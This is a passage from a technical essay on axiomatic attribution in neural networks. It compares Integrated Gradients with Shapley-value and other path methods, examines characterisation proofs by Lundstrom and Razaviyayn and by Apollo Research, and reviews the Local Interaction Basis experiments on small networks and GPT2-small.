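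To prove the claim, take a monotone path from $(0,\dots,0)$ to $(1,\dots,1)$. Suppose $z_i = z_j = u$ at one point on the path, $z_i = z_j = v$ at a later point, and $z_i > z_j$ in between. Let $g(y)$ be 0 below $u$, $y - u$ between $u$ and $v$, and $v - u$ above $v$. The function $F = g(z_i)g(z_j)$ is symmetric and changes only between these two points. If we plot the path with $z_i$ on the horizontal axis, the share of $i$ is the area under the path within the square between $u$ and $v$. The path runs below the diagonal there, so $i$ gets less than half of the total.

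Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, repaired this proof, which originally used a function with two conflicting values in part of the square. They also found that the conclusion is weaker than the 2017 paper claimed. Symmetry preservation constrains a strictly monotone path only when two components have the same baseline and the same actual value, in which case the path has to keep them equal all the way.

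Lerma and Lucas construct a path that is straight when the two coordinates match and curved otherwise. They intended it to be monotone, but from $(0,0)$ to $(1,3)$ its first coordinate is $4t^2 - 3t$, which drops below zero before rising to 1. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a counterexample that is always monotone:

$$\gamma_i(t) = b_i + (z_i - b_i)\,t^{(z_i - b_i)^2}.$$

Components with the same baseline and actual value have the same exponent, so they move together and symmetry holds. The path from $(0,0)$ to $(1, \tfrac12)$ is the curve $(t, \tfrac12 t^{1/4})$. For $F = z_1z_2$, it gives $z_1$ a share of $\int_0^1 \tfrac12 t^{1/4}\,dt = 0.4$ and $z_2$ a share of 0.1, whereas IG gives each 0.25. The path also satisfies a stronger symmetry axiom, which also requires the shares to swap when two symmetric components swap their baselines and actual values.

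Lerma and Lucas call their own path artificial and see no reason to prefer it to a straight line. However, economists already had a natural example in serial cost sharing, one of the methods in Friedman and Moulin's *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* (1995). Under this method, all demands grow at the same rate, and each stops when it reaches its actual level. Equal demands stay equal throughout, so the method preserves symmetry. In the last example, it gives shares of 0.375 and 0.125. But comparing the demands' growth rates is meaningful only if the demands are measured in the same unit.

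### Changes of unit

The counterexample with exponents also depends on units. If we measure $z_2$ in units half as large, it goes from 0 to 1 instead of from 0 to $\tfrac12$. The path becomes straight, and the shares change from 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.25 each, although only the unit has changed.

*Affine scale invariance* rules this out. Let $T$ replace one component $z_i$ with $cz_i + d$, where $c \neq 0$, and leave the others alone. The axiom requires

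$$A(z, b, F) = A(T(z), T(b), F \circ T^{-1}).$$

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of a model with temperature as an input. The temperature should get the same attribution whether it is measured in Fahrenheit or Celsius. Sun and Sundararajan find the axiom especially compelling for attribution because the variables may have no natural unit or zero point.

If every component differs from its baseline, we can rescale the components so that the baseline is $(0,\dots,0)$ and the actual point is $(1,\dots,1)$. A path method that satisfies the axiom must use stretched copies of one master path from $(0,\dots,0)$ to $(1,\dots,1)$. Every component of the master path starts at 0 and ends at 1, so symmetry preservation keeps the path on the diagonal. Stretching the diagonal gives a straight line. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn conclude that IG is the only method with a single monotone path that satisfies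 both axioms. This holds for analytic networks and for ReLU networks, wherever IG exists.

The conditions on the path are necessary. The Shapley value satisfies both axioms but uses several paths. A single path that isn't monotone can also satisfy them. For example, with two components, a path can go from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ via $(0,1)$, return to $(0,0)$ along the diagonal, and go to $(1,1)$ again via $(1,0)$. Its shares are twice the Shapley shares minus the IG shares, so they satisfy both axioms. For $z_1^2z_2$ they are $1/3$ and $2/3$, the reverse of IG's.

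So IG is chosen over the Shapley value here because the method must use a single path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify this requirement on the grounds that a single path takes little computation, which has nothing to do with fairness. The requirement makes no difference for functions on which IG and the Shapley value always agree. For these functions, Sun and Sundararajan proved that only one method satisfies scale invariance, symmetry and the basic axioms.

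A neuron's activation can be rescaled, even though it has no standard units as temperature does. If we double a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights, its activation doubles but the network computes the same function. Training could end at either version, so anyone who accepts implementation invariance has a similar reason to accept this axiom. The zero point can also be shifted, though this seems stranger because zero means that a ReLU neuron is off. The baseline shifts too, so a neuron that was off at the baseline still counts as off there.

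A drawback of the axiom is that it prevents the shape of the path from depending on the endpoints, which excludes paths that bend towards the activations a network typically produces. It also covers only rescalings of one component at a time, not rotations that mix the components of a layer.

### Proportionality

Economists had singled out the Aumann-Shapley method long before IG, without assuming that shares come from a path. In the 1970s Billera, Heath and Raanan proposed it for setting telephone charges, and Cornell University adopted it for its internal telephone bills. Billera and Heath (1982), in *Allocation of Shared Costs*, then derived it from axioms, as Mirman and Tauman did independently in the same year. Samet and Tauman (1982), in *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms*, showed what each axiom contributes. They start with four axioms on the price per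 unit of each good:

- Rescaling: the price per ton is 1,000 times the price per kilogram.
- Consistency: if red and blue cars cost the same to make, so that cost depends only on the total number of cars, both have the same price, which is the price of a car.
- Additivity: if the cost is the sum of labour and materials, so is the price.
- Positivity: no price is negative if costs never fall as production rises.

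Samet and Tauman prove that these axioms allow exactly the prices

$$P_i(F, z) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_i}(tz)\,d\mu(t),$$

where $\mu$ puts non-negative weights on the points of the straight line from 0 to $z$. If all the weight is at the end of the line, with a total of 1, the price is the marginal cost at the actual point. This is the gradient that attribution patching uses. If the weight is spread evenly, the price is the Aumann-Shapley price, and multiplying it by $z_i$ gives IG.

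Completeness holds only if $\mu$ weights all parts of the line equally, because it requires $\int f'(t)\,d\mu(t) = f(1) - f(0) = \int f'(t)\,dt$ for every function $f$ of one variable that goes from 0 to 1. Samet and Tauman also obtain the gradient at the actual point, up to a constant factor, by making positivity stricter, so that prices must be non-negative whenever costs don't decrease near the actual point, even if they decrease elsewhere.

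The straight line comes from rescaling and consistency. Every polynomial is a combination of powers of weighted sums, for example

$$z_1^2z_2 = \tfrac16\bigl[(2z_1 + z_2)^3 - 2(z_1 + z_2)^3 - 6z_1^3 + z_2^3\bigr].$$

In the term $(2z_1 + z_2)^3$, each unit of $z_1$ counts as two units of a common good. So $z_1$ supplies two thirds of the good at $(1,1)$ and receives 18 of the total of 27. It receives 8 of the 16 from $2(z_1+z_2)^3$ and all 6 from $6z_1^3$. Its share of $z_1^2z_2$ is therefore $(18 - 8 - 6)/6 = 2/3$, the same share IG gives.

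Lundstrom and Razaviyayn replace consistency with *proportionality*. If the baseline is zero and $F$ depends only on the sum of the components, component $i$'s share must be proportional to $z_i$. They prove that only IG satisfies this together with linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity. The result covers all attribution methods, path-based or not, on analytic and ReLU networks wherever IG exists. They apply a theorem of Friedman and Moulin to non-decreasing functions, then extend the result to other functions by adding a linear term and to other endpoints by rescaling. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* had stated a version of the result in 2019, but it applied the cost-sharing theorem to networks without addressing the differences between the two settings.

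Dummy isn't on the list because it follows from consistency and rescaling, as Haimanko (2001) shows in *Cost sharing*. If we split a component with no effect on $F$ into two parts that count for different amounts, the parts must have the same price because neither affects $F$. But rescaling makes their prices proportional to the amounts, so both must be zero.

Proportionality assumes that the components are quantities of the same kind. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn illustrate it with investors who each put dollars into a fund, and they admit that it seems more sensible in cost sharing than in machine learning. Inside a network, the axiom suits a neuron that adds up its weighted inputs and applies a ReLU, because the terms in the sum are all amounts of one quantity. For example, let $F = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1 + z_2 - 1)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and actual values $(1, \tfrac12)$. IG divides the total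 of $1/2$ into $1/3$ and $1/6$, in proportion to $z_1$ and $z_2$. The Shapley value gives each input $1/4$, because neither exceeds the threshold alone, so whichever is added last gets credit for the full $1/2$.

Proportionality is harder to defend when a network multiplies unlike quantities. An attention head multiplies a weight, which controls how much it reads from a word, by the information it reads there. Adding the two makes no sense, but the proof for $z_1^2z_2$ relies on sums such as $2z_1 + z_2$. Someone who accepts proportionality only for quantities of the same kind can't use this proof for products of unlike quantities.

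### Symmetric monotonicity

In *Producer Incentives in Cost Allocation*, Young (1985) notes that the way a firm divides common costs gives product managers an incentive to change how they produce. A good method should therefore reward efficiency by not raising a product's unit cost when its marginal cost falls everywhere. Without assuming additivity, Young proved that the Aumann-Shapley method is the only one with a symmetric form of this property.

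Lundstrom and Razaviyayn adapt this to networks as *symmetric monotonicity*. Suppose $z_i \neq b_i$ and $z_j \neq b_j$. If $\partial F/\partial z_i \le \partial G/\partial z_j$ everywhere in the box between $b$ and $z$, the axiom requires

$$\frac{A_i(z,b,F)}{z_i - b_i} \le \frac{A_j(z,b,G)}{z_j - b_j}.$$

A component that stays at its baseline must get zero attribution. On analytic functions, IG is the only attribution method that satisfies this axiom along with completeness, dummy and linearity. For ReLU networks, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn either add non-decreasing positivity or restate the axiom using small finite differences instead of derivatives.

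The proof finds the shares for products of powers by relating each one to a simpler function. For $F = z_1z_2^2$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the derivative with respect to $z_1$ is $z_2^2$. The function $G = z_2^3/3$ has the same derivative with respect to $z_2$. Applying the axiom in both directions shows that $z_1$'s share of $F$ equals $z_2$'s share of $G$, which is $1/3$ because $G$ has no other variable. By completeness, $z_2$ gets the remaining $2/3$ of $F$. Induction extends these steps to all products of powers, and polynomials then approximate the derivatives of any other analytic function. The Shapley value violates the axiom here because it gives $z_1$ half of $F$.

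This example also gives reason to doubt the axiom. The sensitivity to $z_1$ in $F$ depends on how far another component has moved, while the sensitivity to $z_2$ in $G$ depends on how far $z_2$ itself has moved. Symmetric monotonicity treats these cases alike, even though intervening on the components has different effects. Resetting $z_1$ to zero lowers $F$ by 1, since $z_2$ stays at 1, but resetting $z_2$ to zero lowers $G$ by only $1/3$. A researcher who wants to distinguish a joint effect from the curvature of a single component has little reason to accept the axiom.

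Neurons don't respond to incentives, so Young's original argument doesn't apply to them. In the preface to *Cost Allocation*, Young (1985) proposes testing a principle of fairness by whether it would persuade parties with different interests to agree to it voluntarily. Neurons have no interests and can't agree to anything, so an axiom for attribution between them needs another defence, such as that it helps a researcher understand or predict what the network does.

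### Counting factors

The fourth set of axioms starts from the attribution of simple functions. Take a monomial, a product of powers measured from the baseline,

$$F(z) = \prod_j (z_j - b_j)^{m_j},$$

and let $|m|$ be the sum of the exponents. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the straight line, every factor $z_j - b_j$ is $\alpha$ times its final size. Therefore

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 m_i\,\alpha^{|m|-1}F(z)\,d\alpha = \frac{m_i}{|m|}\,F(z).$$

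Each component's share is its exponent divided by the total degree.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn illustrate the rule with $F = z_1^{100}z_2$. With a baseline of zero and both actual values at 2, the total is $2^{101}$. IG divides it 100 to 1 between $z_1$ and $z_2$, while the Shapley value divides it equally. They call the equal split naive given the structure of the function, since 100 of the 101 factors are $z_1$. The effect of small changes supports their view, because raising $z_1$ by one per cent increases $F$ by about 170 per cent, compared with one per cent for $z_2$. However, resetting either component to zero removes the whole output.

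The 100-to-1 split also depends on what we call a component. If we record $y = z_1^{100}$ instead of $z_1$, the function is $yz_2$ and IG divides the total equally. Affine scale invariance doesn't prevent this, because taking a power is not an affine change. The same problem can occur when a neuron squares its input $u$ and its output is multiplied by $z_2$. If all the values go from 0 to 1, IG gives the neuron half of the total when we record its activation after squaring, and two thirds when we record it before. The Shapley value gives it half in both cases, because it uses only the baseline and actual values.

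Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extend the rule to other functions by adding a continuity axiom, which requires the attributions of a function's Taylor polynomials around the baseline to converge to the attributions of the function. Each Taylor polynomial is a sum of monomials, so the monomial rule and linearity determine its attributions, and continuity then determines those of the function. Since IG follows the same monomial rule, any method that satisfies the rule and both axioms must agree with IG.

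This argument covers fewer functions than Lundstrom and Razaviyayn state. They assume that the Taylor polynomials of any analytic function converge throughout the region. The sigmoid function, $1/(1 + e^{-x})$, is analytic, but its Taylor series around 0 converges only for $|x| < \pi$. If its input goes from 0 to 4, the polynomials diverge, and their attributions also diverge by completeness. IG then violates the continuity axiom. The result holds when the series around the baseline converges throughout the box between $b$ and $z$.

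For ReLU networks, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn replace each ReLU with softplus, $\ln(1 + e^{\alpha x})/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ now controls how sharply the curve bends. They prove that IG for the smooth network converges to IG for the ReLU network as $\alpha$ grows, provided almost none of the straight line lies on a kink.

Haimanko's method defines shares even when the line runs along a kink, where IG is undefined. It nudges the direction of travel by random amounts and averages the resulting derivatives. In the earlier example of $\max(z_1, z_2)$, each variable gets the larger nudge equally often, so each gets half, as under the Shapley value. Haimanko proved that this is the only method that satisfies the 1982 axioms on piecewise linear cost functions that never decrease. Adding a linear term, as in the earlier proof for networks, should extend this result to ReLU networks whose output can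 fall.

### Properties that exclude IG

Even with four characterisations of IG, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that there is a single best attribution method, partly because economists have shown that no cost-sharing method has every desirable property. They take the added axioms to describe the contexts in which IG is preferable, and expect other properties to favour other methods in other contexts.

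Friedman and Moulin studied four properties of methods that satisfy additivity and dummy. They found that the only compatible combinations of these properties are three pairs, each of which leads to a different kind of method. One pair leads to methods that average over the orders in which agents arrive, such as the Shapley value.

| Property | IG | Shapley value | Serial cost sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
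| Shares don't depend on units | yes | yes | no |
| An agent's share never falls when its own demand rises | no | yes | yes |
| Shares are proportional to demand when goods are of one kind | yes | no | no |
| Shares stay below a cap when goods are of one kind | no | no | yes |

Demand monotonicity, the property that IG lacks in the second row, can be desirable for neurons too. Take $F = \min(z_1, z_2)$ again, for which IG gives everything to the smaller value. With a baseline of zero and $z_2 = 1$, the share of $z_1$ is 0.9 if $z_1 = 0.9$, but it drops to zero if $z_1$ rises to 1.1, even though $F$ has increased. The Shapley value raises $z_1$'s share from 0.45 to 0.5. A smoothed version of the minimum behaves almost identically, so the kink isn't the cause. A researcher who compares a neuron's scores across inputs could therefore see the score drop sharply when the neuron becomes more active.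 To avoid this while keeping the scores independent of units, the researcher would have to give up proportionality, and therefore IG.

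## The case for the straight path between hidden layers

Affine scale invariance does not cover rotations. *Interpretability*, a short 2024 post by researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that attributions between hidden layers should behave sensibly under rotations, and that only IG's do. The argument starts from the fact that a hidden layer often has no preferred axes, rather than from a view about fair prices.

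### Layers without preferred axes

A layer's activations form a vector $z$, and a basis is a set of axes along which we measure its coordinates. The next layer normally begins by multiplying $z$ by a matrix of weights $W$. If we rotate $z$ by a matrix $R$ and replace $W$ with $WR^{-1}$, the product is $WR^{-1}Rz = Wz$, so the network computes the same function in different coordinates. Apollo Research concludes that any structure that matters for the computation should not depend on the basis.

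The argument is strongest for a transformer's residual stream, a running sum to which each layer adds its output and from which later layers read. *ARO* (2026) shows that rotating the whole stream leaves the transformer's function unchanged if every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream gets the same rotation. The result holds for transformers that normalise the stream by dividing it by its root-mean-square size. Some designs also multiply each coordinate by its own learned gain. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) lists these gains among the parts of a network that can tie it to particular axes.

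Training still leaves traces of the axes used to store the weights. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) studied a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates in its residual stream. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of these coordinates sometimes took extreme values. If the axes were arbitrary, a strong feature would be spread over many coordinates, and the values would look like draws from a normal distribution. The values fit this pattern only after the researchers applied a random rotation.

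However, the model's performance barely depends on these axes. Elhage and colleagues rotated all the matrices of a finished model and found almost no change in its performance. They also trained models that randomly rotate the activations at every read from and write to the residual stream, and these learned just as well. They suspect that the axes stand out because of Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts the size of its updates separately for each stored weight. The rotation results support Apollo Research's premise as far as the function of the residual stream is concerned.

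Neurons are different because a nonlinearity such as ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so a rotation just before it would change the function. Arora and colleagues tested how much this matters by using IG to find circuits for subject-verb agreement in the MLP blocks of Llama 3.1 8B, which contain the model's neurons. The circuits were about 100 times smaller when the components were the neurons just after the nonlinearity than when they were coordinates of the block's output, one matrix multiplication later. They hypothesize that the nonlinearity gives the neurons a privileged basis and that the output has none.

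A layer of neurons has no preferred axes with respect to the next layer. In $F(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wz)$, the matrix $W$ can absorb any rotation of $z$. The nonlinearity that makes the neurons special produced $z$ and isn't part of $F$. An attribution method that uses only $F$, as implementation invariance requires, therefore cannot distinguish neurons from arbitrary directions.

### The fifth axiom

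To state the axiom, let $L$ be the distance from the baseline $b$ to the actual point $z$. Choose new perpendicular axes of unit length, with the first one pointing from $b$ to $z$, and write $y_1, \dots, y_d$ for the coordinates along them, measured from the baseline. The actual point then has coordinates $(L, 0, \dots, 0)$. *Consistency under coordinate transformations* requires

$$A_1 = F(z) - F(b), \qquad A_2 = \dots = A_d = 0.$$

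Apollo Research defends this by arguing that the other directions are inactive on this input, so they can't influence anything. A method that credits them may also have moved the activations outside the subspace where they usually lie, which could make the attributions misleading. The axiom concerns only the upstream layer because linearity already ensures that attributions behave well when we rotate the downstream layer.

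IG satisfies the axiom because only $y_1$ changes along the straight line. It also behaves consistently in every other basis. Let $\bar g$ be the gradient of $F$ averaged over the line. The share of any axis with unit vector $v$ is

$$\bigl(v \cdot (z - b)\bigr)\,(v \cdot \bar g),$$

and the shares in any orthonormal basis add up to $(z-b)\cdot\bar g$. A rotation changes how the total splits, but the two vectors behind it stay the same. For $F = z_1z_2$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, both vectors point along the diagonal. In the original basis each component gets $1/2$, and in the rotated basis the diagonal gets 1 and the direction perpendicular to it gets nothing.

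Other paths can give a nonzero attribution to a direction whose coordinate is zero at both endpoints. For $F = z_1^2z_2$ between the same points, if $z_1$ moves first, the perpendicular coordinate $(z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt2$ rises from 0 to about 0.71, then returns to 0. Integrating along this path attributes $-1/6$ to the perpendicular direction and $7/6$ to the diagonal direction. If $z_2$ moves first, the perpendicular direction gets $1/3$. Averaging over the two orders, which gives the Shapley values in the original basis, attributes $1/12$ to the perpendicular direction.

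### Why only the straight line passes

Apollo Research claims that IG is the only method that satisfies this axiom together with the four shared ones. The proof takes from Friedman's theorem that the method must be an average over monotone paths. It then applies the method to the function

$$G(y) = y_1e^{-cr^2}, \qquad r^2 = y_2^2 + \dots + y_d^2,$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. The graph of $G$ is a ridge above the straight line from the baseline to the actual point. It rises from 0 to $L$ along the line and falls away on both sides, more steeply if $c$ is larger.

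For a given path, the shares of all the off-axis directions $y_2, \dots, y_d$ add up to

$$\sum_{k \ge 2}\int \frac{\partial G}{\partial y_k}\,dy_k = \int y_1\,d\bigl(e^{-cr^2}\bigr) = L - \int e^{-cr^2}\,dy_1.$$

The last step is integration by parts. The boundary term is $L$ because the path starts at $y_1 = 0$ and ends at $y_1 = L$ with $r = 0$.

On a monotone path, every component that moves gets closer to its actual value, so $y_1$ rises whenever anything moves. The exponential is 1 on the straight line and less than 1 elsewhere. The last integral is therefore $L$ for the straight line and less than $L$ for any monotone path that leaves it, so the off-axis total is zero for the straight line and positive for the others. If a method averages over several paths, the positive totals can't cancel, so the average is zero only if all the weight is on the straight line.

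For the path to $(1,1)$ that moves $z_1$ first, $L$ is about 1.41, and the off-axis direction gets 0.20 if $c = 1$ and 1.24 if $c = 100$. When the ridge is steep, the path drops off it almost immediately and gains most of the height at the end, as it returns to the line.

Apollo Research's sketch considers the off-axis directions one at a time and relies on none of them getting a negative share. This can fail with three or more components, because a path can move out along $y_2$ and come back only after moving out along $y_3$, where the ridge is lower. The share of $y_2$ then falls more on the way out than it rises on the way back, so it ends up negative. Using the total share of the off-axis directions avoids the problem.

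### What the axiom leaves open

Taken literally, the fifth axiom doesn't single out IG. It only fixes the attributions in the rotated basis, where the baseline and the actual point differ in a single coordinate, $y_1$. On a path that is monotone in these coordinates, the others can't move, because they would have to reverse direction to return to zero. Every such path is therefore the straight line. If we recalculate the Shapley value in the rotated basis, $y_1$ gets the whole change because it is the only coordinate that differs from the baseline. The Shapley value therefore satisfies the axiom, as does every other average over monotone paths.

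The proof works because it chooses a path in the original basis and keeps that path after the rotation. The missing requirement is that a method must use the same paths in every basis. With this requirement, the conclusion follows almost immediately, because a path that is monotone in every basis, including the rotated one, must be straight.

We can even drop the condition that the paths are monotone. Suppose a method averages over paths of bounded length, keeps the same paths in every basis, and satisfies the fifth axiom for every smooth function.

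1. For an off-axis direction $y_k$, the derivative $\partial G/\partial y_k$ can be any smooth function $g$. The axiom therefore makes the average of $\int g\,dy_k$ over the paths zero for every $g$.
2. Now choose $G$ so that $\partial G/\partial y_1 = g$. The off-axis shares are zero, so by completeness the average of $\int g\,dy_1$ is the change in $G$, which equals the integral of $g$ along the straight line.
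3. A small movement in an original component $z_j$ is a weighted sum of movements in $y_1, \dots, y_d$. By the first two steps, the average of $\int (\partial F/\partial z_j)\,dz_j$ is therefore also the integral along the straight line, which is IG's share for $z_j$.

It is debatable whether a method should keep the same paths when the layer's coordinates change. The argument for requiring this is that a path is a sequence of states of the layer, and describing the states in other coordinates doesn't alter them. If the layer has no preferred axes, nothing justifies a path along the edges of a particular box either. The argument against it is that we divide the total among the components, which are the players. Someone with good reason to think that $z_1$ and $z_2$ are meaningful variables wants to know what happens when each is switched on, and making $z_1 - z_2$ a player defines a different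 game. Economists never needed such an axiom, since no agent demands the difference between two goods, such as telephone calls and letters. The rescaling and consistency axioms that Haimanko lists for Aumann-Shapley prices don't cover rotations.

There is a second gap in the argument, in its use of Friedman's theorem. Apollo Research states that the four shared axioms allow only averages over monotone paths, but Lundstrom and colleagues had shown two years earlier that networks also need non-decreasing positivity for this. The fifth axiom, taken literally, is no substitute. For two components, let $p$ be the midpoint between $b$ and $z$, and define

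$$A_1 = \mathrm{IG}_1 + (z_1 - b_1)(z_2 - b_2)\frac{\partial^2F}{\partial z_1\partial z_2}(p),$$

with the same term subtracted from $\mathrm{IG}_2$ to give $A_2$. This satisfies the four shared axioms for smooth functions, for the same reasons as the earlier example with a mixed derivative. In the rotated basis one coordinate doesn't change, so the extra term vanishes and the fifth axiom holds as well. The method is not an average over monotone paths, and it differs from IG whenever both components change and the mixed derivative at $p$ isn't zero.

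IG is therefore the only method for smooth functions that satisfies the four shared axioms, non-decreasing positivity, the fifth axiom and the requirement to keep the paths. Apollo Research lists fewer conditions, but there is a plausible reason for each addition if the layer has no preferred axes.

### The Local Interaction Basis

The argument doesn't determine which basis to use. To understand how a network generalises, researchers need a small set of directions that it reuses across many inputs. On a single input, however, the best basis seems to be the rotated one above, in which the activation vector is the only active direction. Using that basis would make every activation vector its own feature, which one of the post's authors calls "clearly nonsense".

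Bushnaq and colleagues, also at Apollo Research, looked for such directions with the *Local Interaction Basis* (LIB). They assumed that a layer has no more features than dimensions and that the features need not line up with neurons. They wanted features that affect later layers, and as few strong edges between them as possible. The method works backwards from the last layer and transforms each layer in two steps:

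1. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the activations vary most. The method drops directions with almost no variance and rescales the rest so that all have the same variance.
2. For every input, it computes the gradient of each feature in the next layer with respect to the current layer's activations. It rotates the axes to match the main directions of these gradients, drops directions that have no effect on the next layer, and scales the rest by the size of their effect.

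*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) provides the theory behind LIB. Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function, and the paper looks for a description of the network that is the same for all of them. An earlier version of the basis, which uses gradients of the final output instead of the next layer, hardly depends on the starting coordinates. Its first step gives the activations equal variance in all directions, so any two starting bases then differ only by a rotation or reflection. The main directions of the gradients rotate or reflect in the same way, so the second step finds the same features, apart from their signs. This can fail only if two directions are equally important. In a network without nonlinearities, each LIB feature connects to just one feature in the next layer.

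To measure an edge from feature $j$ to feature $i$ in the next layer, Bushnaq and colleagues apply IG with a baseline of zero on each input $x$ and take the root mean square over the dataset, so that positive and negative attributions don't cancel:

$$A_{ij}(x) = f_j(x)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial z_j}\bigl(\alpha f(x)\bigr)\,d\alpha, \qquad E_{ij} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[A_{ij}(x)^2\bigr]}.$$

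Here $f(x)$ is the vector of upstream features and $F_i$ computes feature $i$ from it. One reason to prefer IG to ablation was that it needs less computation. For two layers with $d$ features each, Apollo Research estimates that measuring every edge's effect on the final output by ablation takes about $d^2$ runs of the network, while the computation for IG grows only in proportion to $d$.

### A shortcut for ReLU layers

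For ReLU layers, Bushnaq and colleagues don't need to compute the integral. They first remove the biases, the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums. To do this, they add an upstream coordinate that always equals 1 and use the biases as its weights. The layer becomes $F(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wz)$, where $z$ includes the extra coordinate.

Doubling $z$ now doubles the output, and in general $F(\alpha z) = \alpha F(z)$ for any positive $\alpha$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $z_j$ shows that the gradient at $\alpha z$ equals the gradient at $z$. It is therefore constant along the line from zero, and the average in the formula for IG is just its value at the end:

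$$\mathrm{IG}_j = z_j\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_j}(z).$$

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove more generally that if $F(\alpha z) = \alpha^kF(z)$ for some $k \ge 1$, IG with a zero baseline is the activation times the gradient, divided by $k$. They removed all the biases from an image network, which had surprisingly little effect on accuracy, and then used this result to attribute the network's output to its inputs in a single backward pass.

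Bushnaq and colleagues turn the biases into a coordinate, which keeps the function but changes the attributions, because the baseline now sets the bias to zero too. In the earlier example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1 + z_2 - 1)$ with actual values $(1, \tfrac12)$, IG gave shares of $1/3$ and $1/6$ with the bias left in place. With the bias as a coordinate, the neuron is on all the way along the line, so the shares are $1$ and $1/2$, and the bias gets $-1$. If the neuron were off at the actual values, every share would be zero. The shares in the example add up to $1/2$ under both methods.

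Attribution patching with a replacement value of zero also uses this formula, but with the opposite sign. For these layers, the method that the axioms justify therefore gives the same scores, apart from the sign, as a local estimate that takes little compute.

The shortcut is only approximate for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many language models use. Bushnaq and colleagues found the approximation good enough and used it throughout. The error for a single neuron depends on its weighted sum. When that sum is 3, the shares from the shortcut add up to 3.04, while the neuron's activation is 3.00. When it is 1, they add up to 1.08 instead of 0.84. When it is $-1$, their total has the wrong sign, at 0.08 instead of $-0.16$.

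### Testing the edges

Bushnaq and colleagues tested how many edges a network needs by ablating the rest. To remove the edge from $j$ to $i$, they used path patching to set $j$ to zero for $i$ alone, then ran the remaining layers on the result. They removed edges from the smallest $E_{ij}$ up, for as long as the network stayed close to its original performance. This works only if the size of an edge is a good guide to its importance.

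They compared LIB with a basis that uses PCA alone, on four networks:

| Network | Performance to preserve | Edges needed with LIB compared with PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | accuracy above 99.9% | fewer across the attention layer in 5 of 5 models, across the MLP layer in 3 of 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | accuracy within 0.1 percentage points | fewer between all layers in 5 of 5 models |
| Tinystories-1M | loss increase below 0.1 | fewer across every attention and MLP layer |
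| GPT2-small | loss increase below 0.1 | slightly fewer across some layers, with noisy results |

The modular addition networks are small transformers that add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. Researchers already knew that such networks represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies, so Bushnaq and colleagues could check the features against a known algorithm. One of the five models needed 133 edges across its attention layer and 82 across its MLP layer. They chose this model's graph because it was the simplest, and its modules mostly separated the frequencies. The clustering was less successful in the other models. LIB was better than PCA at leaving out directions that vary but have no later effect. In the layer between attention and MLP, they counted 3 apparently irrelevant features across the five models for LIB and 14 for PCA. But LIB's features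 were no more likely than PCA's to represent a single frequency, except in one model.

The CIFAR-10 networks sort small photographs into ten classes of animals and vehicles. They have two hidden layers of 60 neurons each and are right less than half the time. About 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to preserve this accuracy. The thickest edges in the graph led to a direction that distinguishes animals from vehicles. Used alone, this direction ranked a random vehicle and a random animal correctly 93.2 per cent of the time, compared with 94.6 per cent for the whole network. PCA spread the distinction over several directions.

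For each image, Bushnaq and colleagues then set the value along this direction to its average for the correct category, animal or vehicle. Accuracy on the ten classes rose from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent. This is good evidence that the feature they found through the graph has the role they thought it had.

The method failed on language models. In GPT2-small, which has 85 million parameters, between 80 and 95 per cent of the edges could be removed in either the LIB or the PCA basis, but the graphs were still too dense to interpret. A word's position in the text explained about 97 per cent of the variance in the first four LIB directions of the layer examined. Most of the other directions had no clear meaning. One responded most strongly to the beginnings of surnames and brand names, such as "Tupperware", but also to many words that didn't fit. The researchers found no modules. Gains over PCA were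 more consistent in Tinystories-1M, a model with about one million parameters that writes simple children's stories, possibly because the researchers could use more data for the smaller model. They write that even a similar gain on GPT2-small would not have been enough for their purposes.

These experiments test the basis more than IG. Bushnaq and colleagues used IG for the edges in both bases and did not report how many edges another attribution method would have needed. The successes therefore show that IG's scores can lead to useful circuits in small networks, but they give no reason to prefer the straight path to others. It is also unclear whether IG caused the failure. A reader suggested that gradients might miss connections in heads whose attention weights are close to 0 or 1, where small changes have almost no effect. One of the LIB researchers replied that evaluating gradients along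 the whole line from a baseline had given similar results.

That researcher's best guess is that language models have more features than dimensions, with only a few active at a time, so no choice of perpendicular axes can separate them. Some of the group's members later stopped looking for a basis of activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) instead splits a network's weights into parts and trains the parts so that as few as possible are needed for any one input.

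If the guess is right, it also limits the fifth axiom. Researchers most often find such features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Bushnaq and colleagues themselves found its features easier to interpret than LIB's. An autoencoder usually computes each number with its own ReLU or a similar nonlinearity, so the list has a privileged basis, and rotating it would destroy the sparsity that the autoencoder was trained to produce. When the upstream components are features of this kind, the lack of a privileged basis is no longer a reason to choose the straight path.

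## The case for a path set by the inputs or the data

The activations in a hidden layer are computed by the layers below it, and many combinations of values never occur. The arguments for the straight line are made as if the activations could take any values. Some researchers therefore regard the path as a modelling choice that should be justified by the states the layer passes through when the input changes.

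### Conductance

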